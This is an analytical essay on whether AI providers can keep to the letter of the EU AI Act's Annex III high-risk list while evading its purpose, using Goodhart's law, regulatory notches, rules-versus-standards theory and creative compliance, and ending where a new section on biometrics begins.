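# Gaming the EU AI Act's high-risk list: can providers keep to the letter of Annex III and evade its purpose?

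## What does the AI Act treat as high-risk, and who decides?

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. The official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the same two legislatures amended it in July 2026. The law bans nine practices, including social scoring, and does not regulate most software. "High-risk" systems fall between these two groups. They are allowed, but they carry the heaviest duties for ordinary AI products.

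A company that makes CV-sorting software would prefer that its product not be classed as high-risk, and under the Act the company makes the first decision. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) call this danger "risk hacking", in which a firm adjusts the measurable features of its system until it falls into a lower risk class. The Act's classification rules determine how much room firms have to do this.

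Under the AI Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. For example, a software company that sells a hiring tool is a provider, and a supermarket chain that uses it to screen applicants is a deployer. If the chain builds a tool for its own personnel department, it is both provider and deployer.

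### The list

Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first, in Article 6(1), is based on product safety. It applies to an AI system that is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, if existing EU product law covers that product and requires an outside assessment before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. All other high-risk systems fall under Article 6(2), which relies on the list of uses in Annex III. A provider's own account of its product matters most under this second route.

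The list, as it stands in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, has 25 entries in eight areas.

| Area | One of the listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Recognising people's emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in running the electricity supply |
| Education and vocational training | Deciding who gets a place at a school or university |
| Employment and workers' management | Filtering job applications |
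| Essential private and public services | Judging whether a person is creditworthy |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Assessing the security risk that a person entering a member state poses |
| Justice and democratic processes | Helping a judge to research and interpret facts and law |

Some entries are much broader than others. The hiring entry covers any system for "the recruitment or selection of natural persons", with job advertising, filtering and candidate evaluation as examples. The insurance entry applies only to life and health insurance, so software that prices car insurance is not on the list. Several entries also contain exceptions. The credit-scoring entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and the entry that covers remote face recognition excludes one-to-one checks that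 someone is who they claim to be.

Annex III is a closed list, so a system for an unlisted use is not high-risk by this route, however much harm it might do. The Commission can add a use only by delegated act (a form of secondary legislation), and must first find that the use carries at least as much risk as those already listed. It can also change or remove entries, and it must review the list every year.

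In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the meaning of "safety component", a term that matters on both routes to high-risk status. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, leave it to the provider to determine that purpose. A system that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Whether it would is a question of fact, so a provider cannot change the answer by describing the product differently. The new definition also applies to software for a water or power network, because the critical-infrastructure entry in Annex III uses the term "safety components".

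### The steps, in order

Take a program that ranks job applicants from their CVs. Its provider has to work through four questions.

*Is it an AI system?* Under the legal definition, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) points out that plenty of software, including some automated decision-making, does not meet this definition. A ranking model trained on past applications does, but a fixed, hand-written rule, such as one rejecting every applicant without a driving licence, probably does not.

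*Does Annex III list its intended purpose?* The Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends for the system, including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the provider's own instructions, sales material and statements, and technical documentation. It separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which falls outside the intended purpose. So if an employer uses a transcription program to grade interviews, against the instructions, that does not make the program's maker the provider of a high-risk system. The employer may become one, because anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties. Under the Commission's draft, a disclaimer counts for little when the rest of the maker's marketing contradicts it. Annex III explicitly lists filtering job applications, so the CV-ranking program clearly meets this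 test.

*Does an exemption apply?* Under Article 6(3), a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no "significant risk of harm to the health, safety or fundamental rights of natural persons". The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives the full wording. One way to meet this test is not to materially influence a decision, meaning that the system has no effect on the decision's substance and thereby its outcome. The exemption applies if the system meets any one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects patterns in earlier decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market, register the system, and give the reasoning to a national authority on request.

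An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, with no exemption available. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as work performance, economic situation, health or reliability. A program that ranks named applicants by their suitability for a job is very close to a textbook case. It would not be exempt even if the provider showed that a recruiter reads every CV afterwards.

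The provider answers all four questions. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission calls this a self-assessment, for which the provider is responsible under the supervision of the market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check products already on the market. No one has to approve the provider's answers beforehand. Article 6(4) puts the assessment on the provider alone, so an employer that buys a hiring tool normally inherits the provider's classification. Gasiola and colleagues, however, write as though deployers could also take a system out of the high-risk class.

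### What the class requires, and what it is for

The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk-management process to identify the risks, estimate them, and reduce them to an acceptable level. The data for training, validating and testing the system must meet quality criteria, and the provider must check for biases likely to harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination. The provider must also document the system in enough detail for an authority to check it against the law, and design it so that people can oversee it. The system must be registered in an EU database. Deployers have duties too, and some must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they start to use it and report the results to the market surveillance authority. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for that assessment until January 2027.

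Nearly all of these requirements apply only to high-risk systems. The Act merely encourages voluntary codes of conduct for what Gasiola and colleagues call minimal-risk systems. The outright bans still apply outside the high-risk class, as do a few transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Data-protection and discrimination law also apply, because they don't depend on the Act's classification.

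A provider whose Annex III system is exempt must write an assessment and register the system in a database. A provider that concludes its system falls outside Annex III altogether has to do neither. This route is much less visible to authorities, because there may be no document for them to request.

The European Commission describes the high-risk class as narrow, meant to catch only systems that carry a "significant risk of harm" to people's health and safety or that damage their fundamental rights. The exemption is likewise open only to systems without such a risk. On its overview page, the Commission observes that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged in a hiring decision or an application for public benefits. The Commission's *Essential Services* page adds that systems used for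 benefits can significantly affect a person's livelihood.

The Act also defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. According to Gasiola and colleagues, the Commission has presented no specific method for calculating it, from its original impact assessment of the Act through to its recent guidelines. They think a method that starts from severity is possible, though they concede that the choice of method is political. They also warn that leaving the choice to providers and deployers would invite the under-classification they call risk hacking. There is no obvious way to multiply the probability of an unfair rejection by the severity of an infringement of the right to non-discrimination, so two honest assessors could reach very different results, and a dishonest one could easily defend a low estimate.

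Even without a number, the definition of risk is good enough to distinguish evasion from a legitimate change of class. If a provider rebuilds its hiring tool so that it only schedules interviews and no longer scores anyone, the software is less likely to reject someone unfairly, and the tool deserves the lighter class. It is evasion if the provider gets the lighter class by rewriting the brochure while employers keep rejecting the same applicants based on the same scores, because the risk is unchanged.

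### Two kinds of self-assessment

For most of the categories in Annex III, no outside inspector checks a system, even when it counts as high-risk.

In EU product law, conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider shows that a product meets the legal requirements. Sometimes it involves a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*, providers of systems in seven of the eight areas, from critical infrastructure to justice, assess their own compliance through "internal control", with no notified body.

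Biometrics is a partial exception. The provider may choose internal control if it has fully applied harmonised standards (European technical standards written at the Commission's request) or common specifications, which the Commission can issue in their place. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, which is an outside assessor. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one harmonised standard had come out, on quality management. If the duties applied today, a provider of emotion-recognition software would probably need a notified body because there are too few standards to apply.

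A provider of hiring software therefore decides whether the high-risk duties apply and, if they do, whether it has met them. People call both decisions self-assessment, but mistakes in them have different consequences. A provider that accepts the high-risk label but does the conformity work badly must still register in the database and produce technical documentation that an authority can compare with the product. A provider that wrongly classifies its software as not high-risk never reaches the conformity stage and, under that classification, does not have to produce technical documentation. At most, if it relied on the exemption, it leaves a written assessment and a database entry.

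### Dates, and the state of the guidance

The rules for Annex III systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in the 2026 amendment the European Parliament and Council moved that date to 2 December 2027, and the date for the product-safety route to 2 August 2028, citing late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The postponement covers Article 6 itself and the duties that follow from it, so no provider has yet had to classify a system under the Annex III rules with legal effect, and no authority has had a classification to correct. Evidence on whether providers will game the list therefore has to come from the legal text, the Commission's reading of it, and older laws under which firms classified themselves.

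The Commission's interpretation is still provisional. Article 6(5) required it to issue guidelines, with a comprehensive list of practical examples, by 2 February 2026. It missed that deadline and published a draft on 19 May. The consultation closed on 23 July, and Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

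The final text will not be binding either, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but market surveillance authorities are likely to start from it when they assess a provider's reasoning. In *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke warned clients that the exemption could prove narrower than many providers anticipate. *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reports business groups' complaints that the draft leaves legal uncertainties and risks covering too many systems, including general-purpose AI. If the Commission gives way, it may loosen some of the limits in the May draft before the rules apply.

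## What do Goodhart's law and the study of loopholes predict?

Until the Annex III rules apply, any forecast of how providers will behave has to start from theory. Economists and lawyers have long studied what happens when an authority uses an indicator to govern, and the best-known result comes from monetary policy.

In the 1970s several central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply, because the two had moved together in the past. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. He intended the line as a joke. In his later account, reposted as *Goodharts law* (2018), he recalls that the oil shock and property boom of 1973–74 might have weakened such relationships anyway. He found it remarkable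 that the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the quantities central banks had chosen as targets.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that the social psychologist Donald Campbell arguably had the idea first. Campbell thought that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern condensed the idea into the form most people now quote: a measure that becomes a target is no longer a good measure.

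The legislators behind the AI Act care about risk to people, which is hard to observe. An authority can easily check a proxy for that risk, which is whether the provider's documents describe a use on the list. Before the Act, a company described its hiring software in whatever way would sell it to employers, so the description was a fair guide to the use. Once the description also determines whether the company must meet the high-risk duties, it becomes a worse guide. Campbell's point about distortion also applies, because if a clear manual is evidence that a product is for hiring, the provider has a reason to write a vague one, and employers then know less about how to use the product safely.

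### Four variants, and how far they fit a list

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that people tend to group under Goodhart's law. In their model, a regulator cares about a goal, *G*, but can observe only a metric, *M*, and accepts every case in which *M* reaches some threshold.

Suppose first that the metric is the goal plus random error. Cases with a very high *M* will then tend to have both a high *G* and a large positive error, so *G* will usually be lower than *M* suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart, and it affects every inexact metric, even when everyone is honest. It fits Annex III poorly. A use is either on the list or off it, so there is no extreme end of a scale where large errors could collect. Regressional Goodhart probably did affect the legislators' choice of entries, since they picked the uses that looked most dangerous, and some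 of those will have looked more dangerous than they are.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when cases move outside the range in which a metric used to work. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Annex III's yes-or-no categories have no extreme values, but the products they classify can change. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, a program for screening CVs usually did only that. A general-purpose model that can screen CVs, write poems and summarise contracts has no single purpose to check against the list, and the link between purpose and risk may be much weaker for such a model.

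In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own intervention changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. For example, a planner who builds many windmills where the wind is strong will slow the wind. Something similar could happen if the high-risk duties make specialised hiring tools more expensive and some employers paste CVs into a general chatbot instead. Unlisted software would then become riskier on average, without any provider relabelling a product or anyone acting in bad faith. This is a guess about how employers would respond.

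The fourth variant, adversarial Goodhart, fits best because it includes other people who respond to the metric. The standard example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, though the story may be a legend. People bred cobras to collect the money, and the country ended up with more snakes. In Manheim and Garrabrant's notation, the bounty adds the metric *M* to the agent's own goal *G*ₐ, so the agent now pursues *G*ₐ + *M*. The agent then looks for a factor *Y* that affects *M* and that the regulator overlooked or treated as constant. *Y* was breeding in the cobra story, and under Annex III it could be the wording of a manual, how a provider divides a product into parts, or the launch date.

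They also describe a version in which the regulator offers no incentive, and agents only need to know which metric the regulator will use. A company that wants to sell intrusive personality scoring without much oversight could offer it to car insurers, whose software is not on the list. Every statement the company makes about its product may be true. But if enough companies choose their markets this way, the unlisted group fills up with the products legislators would have worried about.

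The test of "significant risk" in Article 6(3) does rest partly on a score, the probability of harm. Gasiola and colleagues point out that this probability depends heavily on which event the provider counts. A hypothetical tool might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of unfairly rejecting any given applicant, so harm looks very unlikely if the provider counts by applicant. But if the tool screens 50,000 people a year and its errors are independent, the chance that it unfairly rejects at least one of them is over 99%. Gasiola and colleagues add that a provider that treats unobserved harms as having zero probability has a reason to collect little data. A provider that calculates the risk in several ways and reports the lowest figure is selecting for estimates that err on the low side, so regressional Goodhart does apply here.

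### Why cases gather just outside a boundary

A yes-or-no category also concentrates the provider's incentives at the category's boundary. A company that halves the number of applicants its hiring tool rejects unfairly has greatly reduced the risk, but the tool stays in the same legal class. Moving the tool just outside that class would save nearly the whole cost of the duties, however small the change.

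Economists call a step like this a notch. Let *C* be the cost of the high-risk duties to a provider, and let *m* be the cost of leaving the class, including lost features, lost sales and the chance of a penalty. The provider gains by leaving whenever *m* is less than *C*. For a product in the middle of the class, such as a program that decides which applicants to reject, *m* is large because the provider would have to give up the thing it sells. For a product near the edge, *m* may be only the cost of rewriting a brochure. Providers therefore move products near the edge out of the class, which leaves a gap just inside the boundary and a cluster just outside it. If duties rose gradually with risk, a small change to a product would save little, and providers would have no reason to cluster their products this way.

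The US Gas Guzzler Tax shows this happening with a measured quantity. The tax is zero for a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon and $1,000 for one rated at 22.4, and it rises in further steps to $7,700 for the least efficient models. Over 10,000 miles, the difference between 22.4 and 22.5 is about two gallons of petrol. Official fuel-economy labels also have steps because they show whole miles per gallon, so a tiny improvement can raise the displayed figure by one.

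Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, examined how carmakers respond to both kinds of step. Nothing in the engineering of a car makes 22.5 a natural stopping point, so if carmakers ignored the steps, ratings just above a step would be about as common as ratings just below it. A surplus on the favourable side is a sign that carmakers were aiming for it. Sallee and Slemrod found that carmakers manipulate their ratings precisely, so that cars just qualify for the better treatment.

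The carmakers had to get past an official test procedure to do this. A software provider that wants to change its product's intended purpose starts by editing its own documents, which is usually cheaper, so one might expect the effect to be at least as strong under Annex III. It will be harder to detect because hiring tools can't be plotted on a numerical scale of how close they come to being listed. Evidence of crowding will have to come from how providers describe and build their products.

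### Why draw a sharp line at all?

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, Diver (1983) uses the American rule that commercial pilots had to retire at 60 to illustrate the choice facing a rule-maker, and compares three possible drafts. The first bars anyone from flying a commercial aircraft after their sixtieth birthday. The second bars anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident" from flying. The third is a set of tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and many other variables.

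Diver judges the drafts by three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have a settled meaning for the people who use it, accessible if they can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results the rule-maker wanted. Everyone understands the birthday rule, but it is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive in legal terms, because it grounds safe pilots of 61 and lets some dangerous pilots of 58 keep flying. The wording of the "unreasonable risk" version matches the purpose, but two examiners may read it in opposite ways. The tables might sort pilots accurately, but they are laborious to use.

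Annex III is closer to the birthday rule. The hiring entry is broad enough to cover mild tools along with harsh ones, and the insurance entry omits car insurance however badly a particular program treats drivers. Article 6(3) is meant to soften the list by exempting the harmless cases. Diver considers the same remedy for the pilots, with an exception for especially fit sixty-year-olds, and finds that it shifts the difficulty to defining "fit". "Reasonably healthy" is vague, "able to press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes" is clear but irrelevant, and the full medical tables are cumbersome. The drafters of the exemption had the same problem with phrases such as "narrow procedural task".

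Lawyers call the vague kind of draft a standard, as opposed to a rule. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by timing. Officials decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court or an authority decides what a standard requires afterwards, when it judges what somebody did. Rules take more work to write and standards take more work to interpret and apply, so a rule is worth writing when the same question will arise thousands of times. Kaplow treats complexity as a separate matter, since a rule can be as simple as an age limit or as complex as a tax code. In the AI Act, the list is mostly a rule and "significant risk" is a standard. The Commission's guidelines turn part of that standard into rules by giving examples in advance.

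Diver expects precise rules to reduce evasion, because an inspector can quickly establish whether somebody broke one, which discourages people from trying. Precision is therefore especially useful against offences that are easy to hide. This is mostly compatible with the prediction that a sharp boundary attracts gaming, because gaming depends on whether the regulated party can change the fact that the rule tests. A pilot cannot change a date of birth to avoid an age limit, whereas a provider writes its own statement of intended purpose and can write a different one next year.

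### Working to rule

The socio-legal scholar Doreen McBarnet describes how people use a law's precision against it through "creative compliance", keeping to the letter of the law while defeating the policy behind it. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) draws on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators, and on joint research with Christopher Whelan. A taxpayer who pays, willingly or grudgingly, complies, while one who carries undeclared cash abroad in a suitcase does not. The creative complier hires lawyers to restructure the transaction so that the tax no longer applies, and then says, often correctly, that this is perfectly legal.

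McBarnet writes that such lawyers look for gaps in the law, express exemptions, and rigid definitions or thresholds, and her examples show all of them in use. When the British government proposed value added tax on domestic fuel, some universities sold their boilers to separate companies. The companies bought the fuel, reclaimed the tax, and sold the universities hot water, which carried no tax. The students' hot water supply did not change. In another case, legislators stopped employers from avoiding national insurance by paying bonuses in shares, and extended the charge to any commodity that traded on a recognised exchange. Employers then paid bonuses in fine wine, which did not trade on one.

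The "orphan subsidiary" is her clearest case and the one most like a classification problem. In the 1980s a British parent company had to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its own accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled the composition of its board. This created a notch at 50%, so A would take exactly half of the shares and let its bank hold the rest. Each appointed half of the directors, but A's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one. A controlled every decision, but B fell outside the definition, so A could keep B's borrowing out of its accounts.

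Legislators responded in 1989 with a much broader definition, which depended on whether one company actually exercised a "dominant influence" over another, and they deliberately did not define that term further. Companies then set up joint ventures owned 50–50, and each partner claimed that neither was in control. McBarnet concludes that better drafting will not be enough while companies and their advisers treat law as "a material to be worked on". Some providers will treat Annex III the same way, and they will find all three of her materials in it: unlisted uses, four exempting conditions, and definitions such as those of "AI system" and "profiling".

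British accounting regulators tried to close loopholes with the obvious remedy, a general standard that companies must report the substance of their transactions, not just their form. The standard took nine years and four drafts because critics called it vague and impractical. Companies then asked for guidance on applying it, and some treated the examples in the guidance as new rules to work around. By 2001 the enforcement body had used the standard once, against a small company. The AI Act may have the same problem, because the Commission must publish practical examples with its guidelines. Honest providers need those examples to classify their products, but others can use them as a template for avoiding the high-risk classification.

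Apart from the lobbying, there is also a serious case against vague standards. McBarnet accepts that the uncertainty is a real concern. Critics of the British tax courts complained that judges who looked past the form of a transaction were changing the law after the event and giving officials arbitrary power. Diver adds that transparent rules help to ensure equal treatment, because the result depends less on which official decides, and that this pushes rule-makers with large, decentralised enforcement staffs towards clear lines. The AI Act relies on national authorities in 27 member states. If "significant risk" were the whole test, the same hiring tool could easily be high-risk in one country and exempt in the next, and a small provider could not afford to investigate the reason.

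Uncertainty can also deter companies from exploiting loopholes. David Tweedie, who chaired the British accounting standards board, compared his new regime to a cross-eyed javelin thrower, who may not win but keeps the crowd alert. McBarnet points out that the effect wears off if no one faces a real risk of enforcement.

*Constructing Compliance* challenges the idea that a law has a fixed letter and a fixed spirit. It argues that the meaning of a tax rule emerges partly from dealings between those who apply it and those who must obey it, and that the best design combines general principles of purpose with detailed rules. The AI Act comes quite close to this design, with a detailed list and a general test of risk. But under Annex III the provider classifies its own system first, and in many cases an authority may never review that decision. If the meaning of the rules emerges from practice,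 it will therefore depend mostly on what providers do.

### Redesign, avoidance and misclassification

A product can leave the high-risk class in ways that deserve very different responses. Consider again a company whose program ranks job applicants from their CVs.

The company might remove the ranking and keep only the function that puts CVs into a common format, so that recruiters receive every application in order of arrival. The risk falls because the program can no longer rank a good candidate last, and the company has a good claim to the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. The Act works as intended when a provider chooses a real redesign like this.

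Alternatively, the company might replace its trained model with a fixed table of points for degrees, job titles and gaps in employment, which its staff write and adjust until it rejects nearly the same applicants as before. Such a table is probably not an AI system. If so, the company has classified its product correctly, and the change is lawful avoidance. A rejected applicant might, however, be able to read the table, which they could not do with the old model. That would be a real gain for applicants, and a reason to compare their outcomes before calling any change an evasion.

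The company might instead leave the program unchanged, rename the ranking a "suggested reading order" in the manual, and declare the system exempt as preparatory work, while its sales staff show employers how to keep only the top twenty names. This will be unlawful misclassification once the rules apply, because the program still profiles applicants, which rules out the exemption. A company that honestly misreads the rules will also break the law, but it won't be gaming them.

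Only lawful avoidance and deliberate misclassification count as gaming, because both change a system's class without changing its risk. An authority can correct a misclassification under the existing text, but lawful avoidance continues until somebody changes the text or a court reads it more broadly. The line between the two may stay unclear for years. McBarnet observes that nobody can say whether a scheme is legal until a court has ruled on it, and that many schemes succeed because no one contests them. A careful legal opinion also protects a company that turns out to be wrong, because its mistake looks like a failed argument rather than fraud.

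### Where gaming should appear

If the theory is right, providers of hiring and credit tools will change their descriptions more than their software. In the months around December 2027, they are likely to replace words such as "rank" and "score" in their product pages and manuals with "organise" and "support", while the functions stay much the same. Researchers could test this with archived web pages and release notes. They should also follow Goodhart in comparing targets with everything else, by checking whether the wording changes as much for similar products that are not on the list, such as software that scores sales leads. If it does, fashion in marketing would explain the change better than the Act would.

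Gaming should also be concentrated near the edges of the list. A product that records and transcribes job interviews needs only one optional feature to evaluate candidates, so its provider can move it across the boundary by adding or removing that feature. No such small change would take off the list a system built to assess the security risk of travellers at a border.

Goodhart's law and the study of loopholes predict that providers will mainly game the legal tests that depend on what the provider says, and much less the tests of fact. The amended definition of a safety component contains both kinds, so disputes about water and power software should mostly concern a component's stated purpose rather than the danger if it fails. In hiring, profiling blocks the exemption for most ranking tools, so providers will probably try to keep these tools off the list altogether or argue that the tools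 don't profile anyone.

A provider can argue that its product is exempt or that it was never on the list, but only the exemption requires a written assessment and a database entry. Where both arguments are available, most providers will probably choose the second. The EU database would then contain few exempt hiring tools compared with the number on sale, and the assessments behind those entries would closely follow the Commission's examples. However, a low count could also mean that most providers had accepted the high-risk classification.

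Researchers could gather some evidence before 2027. Diver proposes giving the same hypothetical cases to a sample of the people who must apply a rule. The researcher counts how often they agree with each other, which measures the rule's transparency, and how often they reach the answer the rule-maker wanted, which measures its congruence. With Annex III, compliance lawyers would probably agree fairly often on whether a use is on the list and much less often on whether an exemption applies. Researchers could also tell half the lawyers that they work for the provider and the other half that they work for the authority. Any difference in how the two groups classify the same product would be a direct estimate of how much room the text leaves for self-interest.

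These predictions could fail. Large employers may refuse to buy a hiring tool without high-risk documentation, which would make providers want the label, and cautious lawyers may advise clients to accept the duties when in doubt. Widespread over-classification of this kind would count strongly against the theory. The notch gives providers a reason to avoid high-risk classification, but how many will act on it depends on the chance of being caught and the penalty.

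## Can a provider describe a system out of the listed uses?

A provider that wants to avoid the high-risk duties can start with how it describes its system. Nearly every entry in Annex III covers systems "intended to be used" for something, and in its draft guidelines the European Commission equates that phrase with the intended purpose as the provider defines it. A hiring tool can therefore be high-risk before any employer uses it.

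The legislators had good reasons to write the rule this way. A provider has to classify its system before selling it, when nobody has used it yet, and the maker of a translation program can't reasonably be held responsible for every employer who runs cover letters through it. But suppose two companies sell the same language model with the same interface, one as a "recruitment assistant" and the other as a "document assistant". If only the name mattered, the first company would have to pay to comply with the duties, and the second could undercut it.

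The definition in Article 3(12) makes this harder because it covers instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. A provider that wants to stay off the list must describe the system the same way to engineers, regulators and customers, and recruiters may not buy a product if they are never told it can rank applicants. This commercial pressure probably keeps most providers of specialised hiring tools honest. It has much less effect on providers of general chatbots, because recruiters already know what those can do.

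A provider cannot take a system off the list by adding a human reviewer to its description because, as the European Commission points out, human involvement does not change what the system is for.

### Broad claims and disclaimers

The European Commission also anticipated vague descriptions and disclaimers. It asks providers to describe a system's functions and intended use unambiguously. If a provider's materials present the system as suitable for almost any setting or task, without consistently limiting it or ruling out high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. This applies in particular where the system's capabilities make them feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

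Under the draft, a provider also cannot exclude high-risk uses merely by saying so, for example in its terms of service, if the product's overall presentation, examples or positioning promotes them. Any limits must be clear, concrete and coherent across all the materials. The Commission includes contracts, terms of service and usage policies in these materials, although Article 3(12) does not name them.

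Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) warns that broad disclaimers and generic contractual exclusions will not work, and advises providers to draft carefully. This is sound advice for an honest company, but a company that wanted to keep its product and avoid the high-risk label would do the same.

### An assistant for the personnel department

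Suppose a company sells a general-purpose assistant to HR departments. The assistant drafts letters, summarises documents and answers questions about uploaded files. It will also rank CVs if a recruiter uploads them and asks it to.

Suppose the company's website promises help with "every task in your HR department" and excludes nothing. Recruitment is one of an HR department's main tasks, so the company has implicitly said that the assistant is for hiring, which puts the system on the high-risk list.

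Suppose the terms of service forbid customers from using the system to evaluate applicants, but the sales demonstration shows a recruiter picking the best five of eighty candidates, and the product includes a ready-made prompt for comparing CVs. The Commission wrote its rule on disclaimers for this case. The system stays on the list because the company promotes the use it claims to exclude.

The case is harder when a company describes its system consistently. Its website, manual, contract and demonstrations all show the assistant drafting holiday policies and answering staff questions about parental leave. They all exclude assessing applicants or employees, and there is no prompt for CVs. The assistant will still rank applicants for any recruiter who asks. This system is probably outside the list, because under the draft a foreseeable high-risk use counts against providers that present a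 system broadly without limiting its uses, and this provider has limited them.

Whether that is gaming depends on what customers do. If the ban works and few of them upload CVs, the company has reduced the risk along with its legal duties. If half of them upload CVs, and the company knows this from support requests, the exclusion has changed the system's legal classification but barely reduced the risk. The draft has no test to distinguish these outcomes. The Commission could ask such a provider to show that the assistant refuses to rank applicants, or that the company closes accounts that ignore the ban, but it asks only for consistent descriptions.

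An authority would still have one argument from the text. The definition of intended purpose includes the provider's "statements", and a support agent who helps a recruiter improve a ranking prompt has arguably made a statement of this kind. If the provider's staff say nothing, responsibility may move to the customer. DLA Piper (2026) notes that a user who puts a general system to a high-risk use may take on the provider's obligations.

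### Does Article 3(12) support this reading?

The rule on disclaimers follows easily from the wording of Article 3(12), which counts sales material alongside the instructions. A provider that promotes a use in one document therefore cannot exclude it by prohibiting it in another.

The rule on broad presentation is harder to defend. The Act's definition of intended purpose refers to "the specific context and conditions of use", and a provider that advertises its system with "ask it anything" has not specified a context. Yet the Commission would treat that provider as intending every listed use the system could feasibly perform, including hiring and credit scoring. It supports this with reasonable foreseeability, which the Act uses to define misuse. But the Commission acknowledges two paragraphs earlier in the same draft that reasonably foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended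 purpose.

A decent reply is that general words include particular cases. A landlord who lets a shop "for any trade" can't object when the tenant opens a bakery. Similarly, a use is misuse only if it departs from the product's purpose, so if a provider offers its product for everything, no use can be misuse. The reply works well against "every task in your HR department", but it is weaker against a company that lists functions, such as drafting and summarising, without naming a setting for them.

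BSA, a trade association for business software companies, wants the Commission to drop much of this approach. Its July submission, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), argues that the draft would "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose systems. BSA wants contractual limits and acceptable-use policies to count when a provider classifies its system, and wants the customer who chooses the high-risk use to be responsible for it. *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026), which BSA published in September, adds that the Commission has turned a test of intended purpose into a test of capability, and asks it to delete the sentence on feasible and foreseeable uses.

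BSA's best argument comes from Article 25, which makes someone a provider if they change a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The article expressly includes general-purpose systems not previously classified as high-risk, so the legislators must have expected some general-purpose systems not to be high-risk. If broad marketing made them all high-risk, this part of Article 25 would almost never apply. But it can still apply under the draft, because a general-purpose system is not high-risk if its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses.

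The 2026 amendment also gives legal weight to a clear exclusion, which is close to the Commission's position. It requires the original provider to help, with documentation and technical access, anyone who turns its system into a high-risk one, unless the provider "has clearly specified" that nobody is to change the system in that way.

BSA also overstates what the Commission demands. According to BSA, a general-purpose system would be high-risk unless its provider prevents every foreseeable high-risk use, which no provider can technically do. The draft requires limits in the provider's descriptions and doesn't mention technical locks, so it is easier to satisfy, and to game, than BSA suggests. BSA's own wording would make gaming even easier. If a general-purpose label and a clear notice that the product was not designed for high-risk uses were enough, the seller of the "every task" assistant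 could probably avoid the high-risk classification by adding a sentence to its website.

BSA makes a stronger point when it asks for examples of sufficient contractual limits, since the general principles contain none and an honest provider needs to know what would be enough. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary, is more positive about the draft than industry has been, calling it the "rigorous interpretive guidance" that industry had been asking for.

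The draft looks too lenient to a rejected applicant, because the assistant ranked her CV whether or not its provider had mentioned CVs. A test based on what a system can do would cover that assistant, but it would also cover nearly every other general-purpose assistant in Europe, including those that people use only for recipes and homework. The legislators deliberately chose purpose over capability, which is defensible. They are much less likely to have meant to favour a company that knows customers use its product to screen applicants and keeps quiet about it, but the draft does not close that gap.

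### Faces and jackets

Besides rewording its sales material, a provider can build or describe its product so that it falls just outside an entry in Annex III. The biometrics entry has several limits that make this possible.

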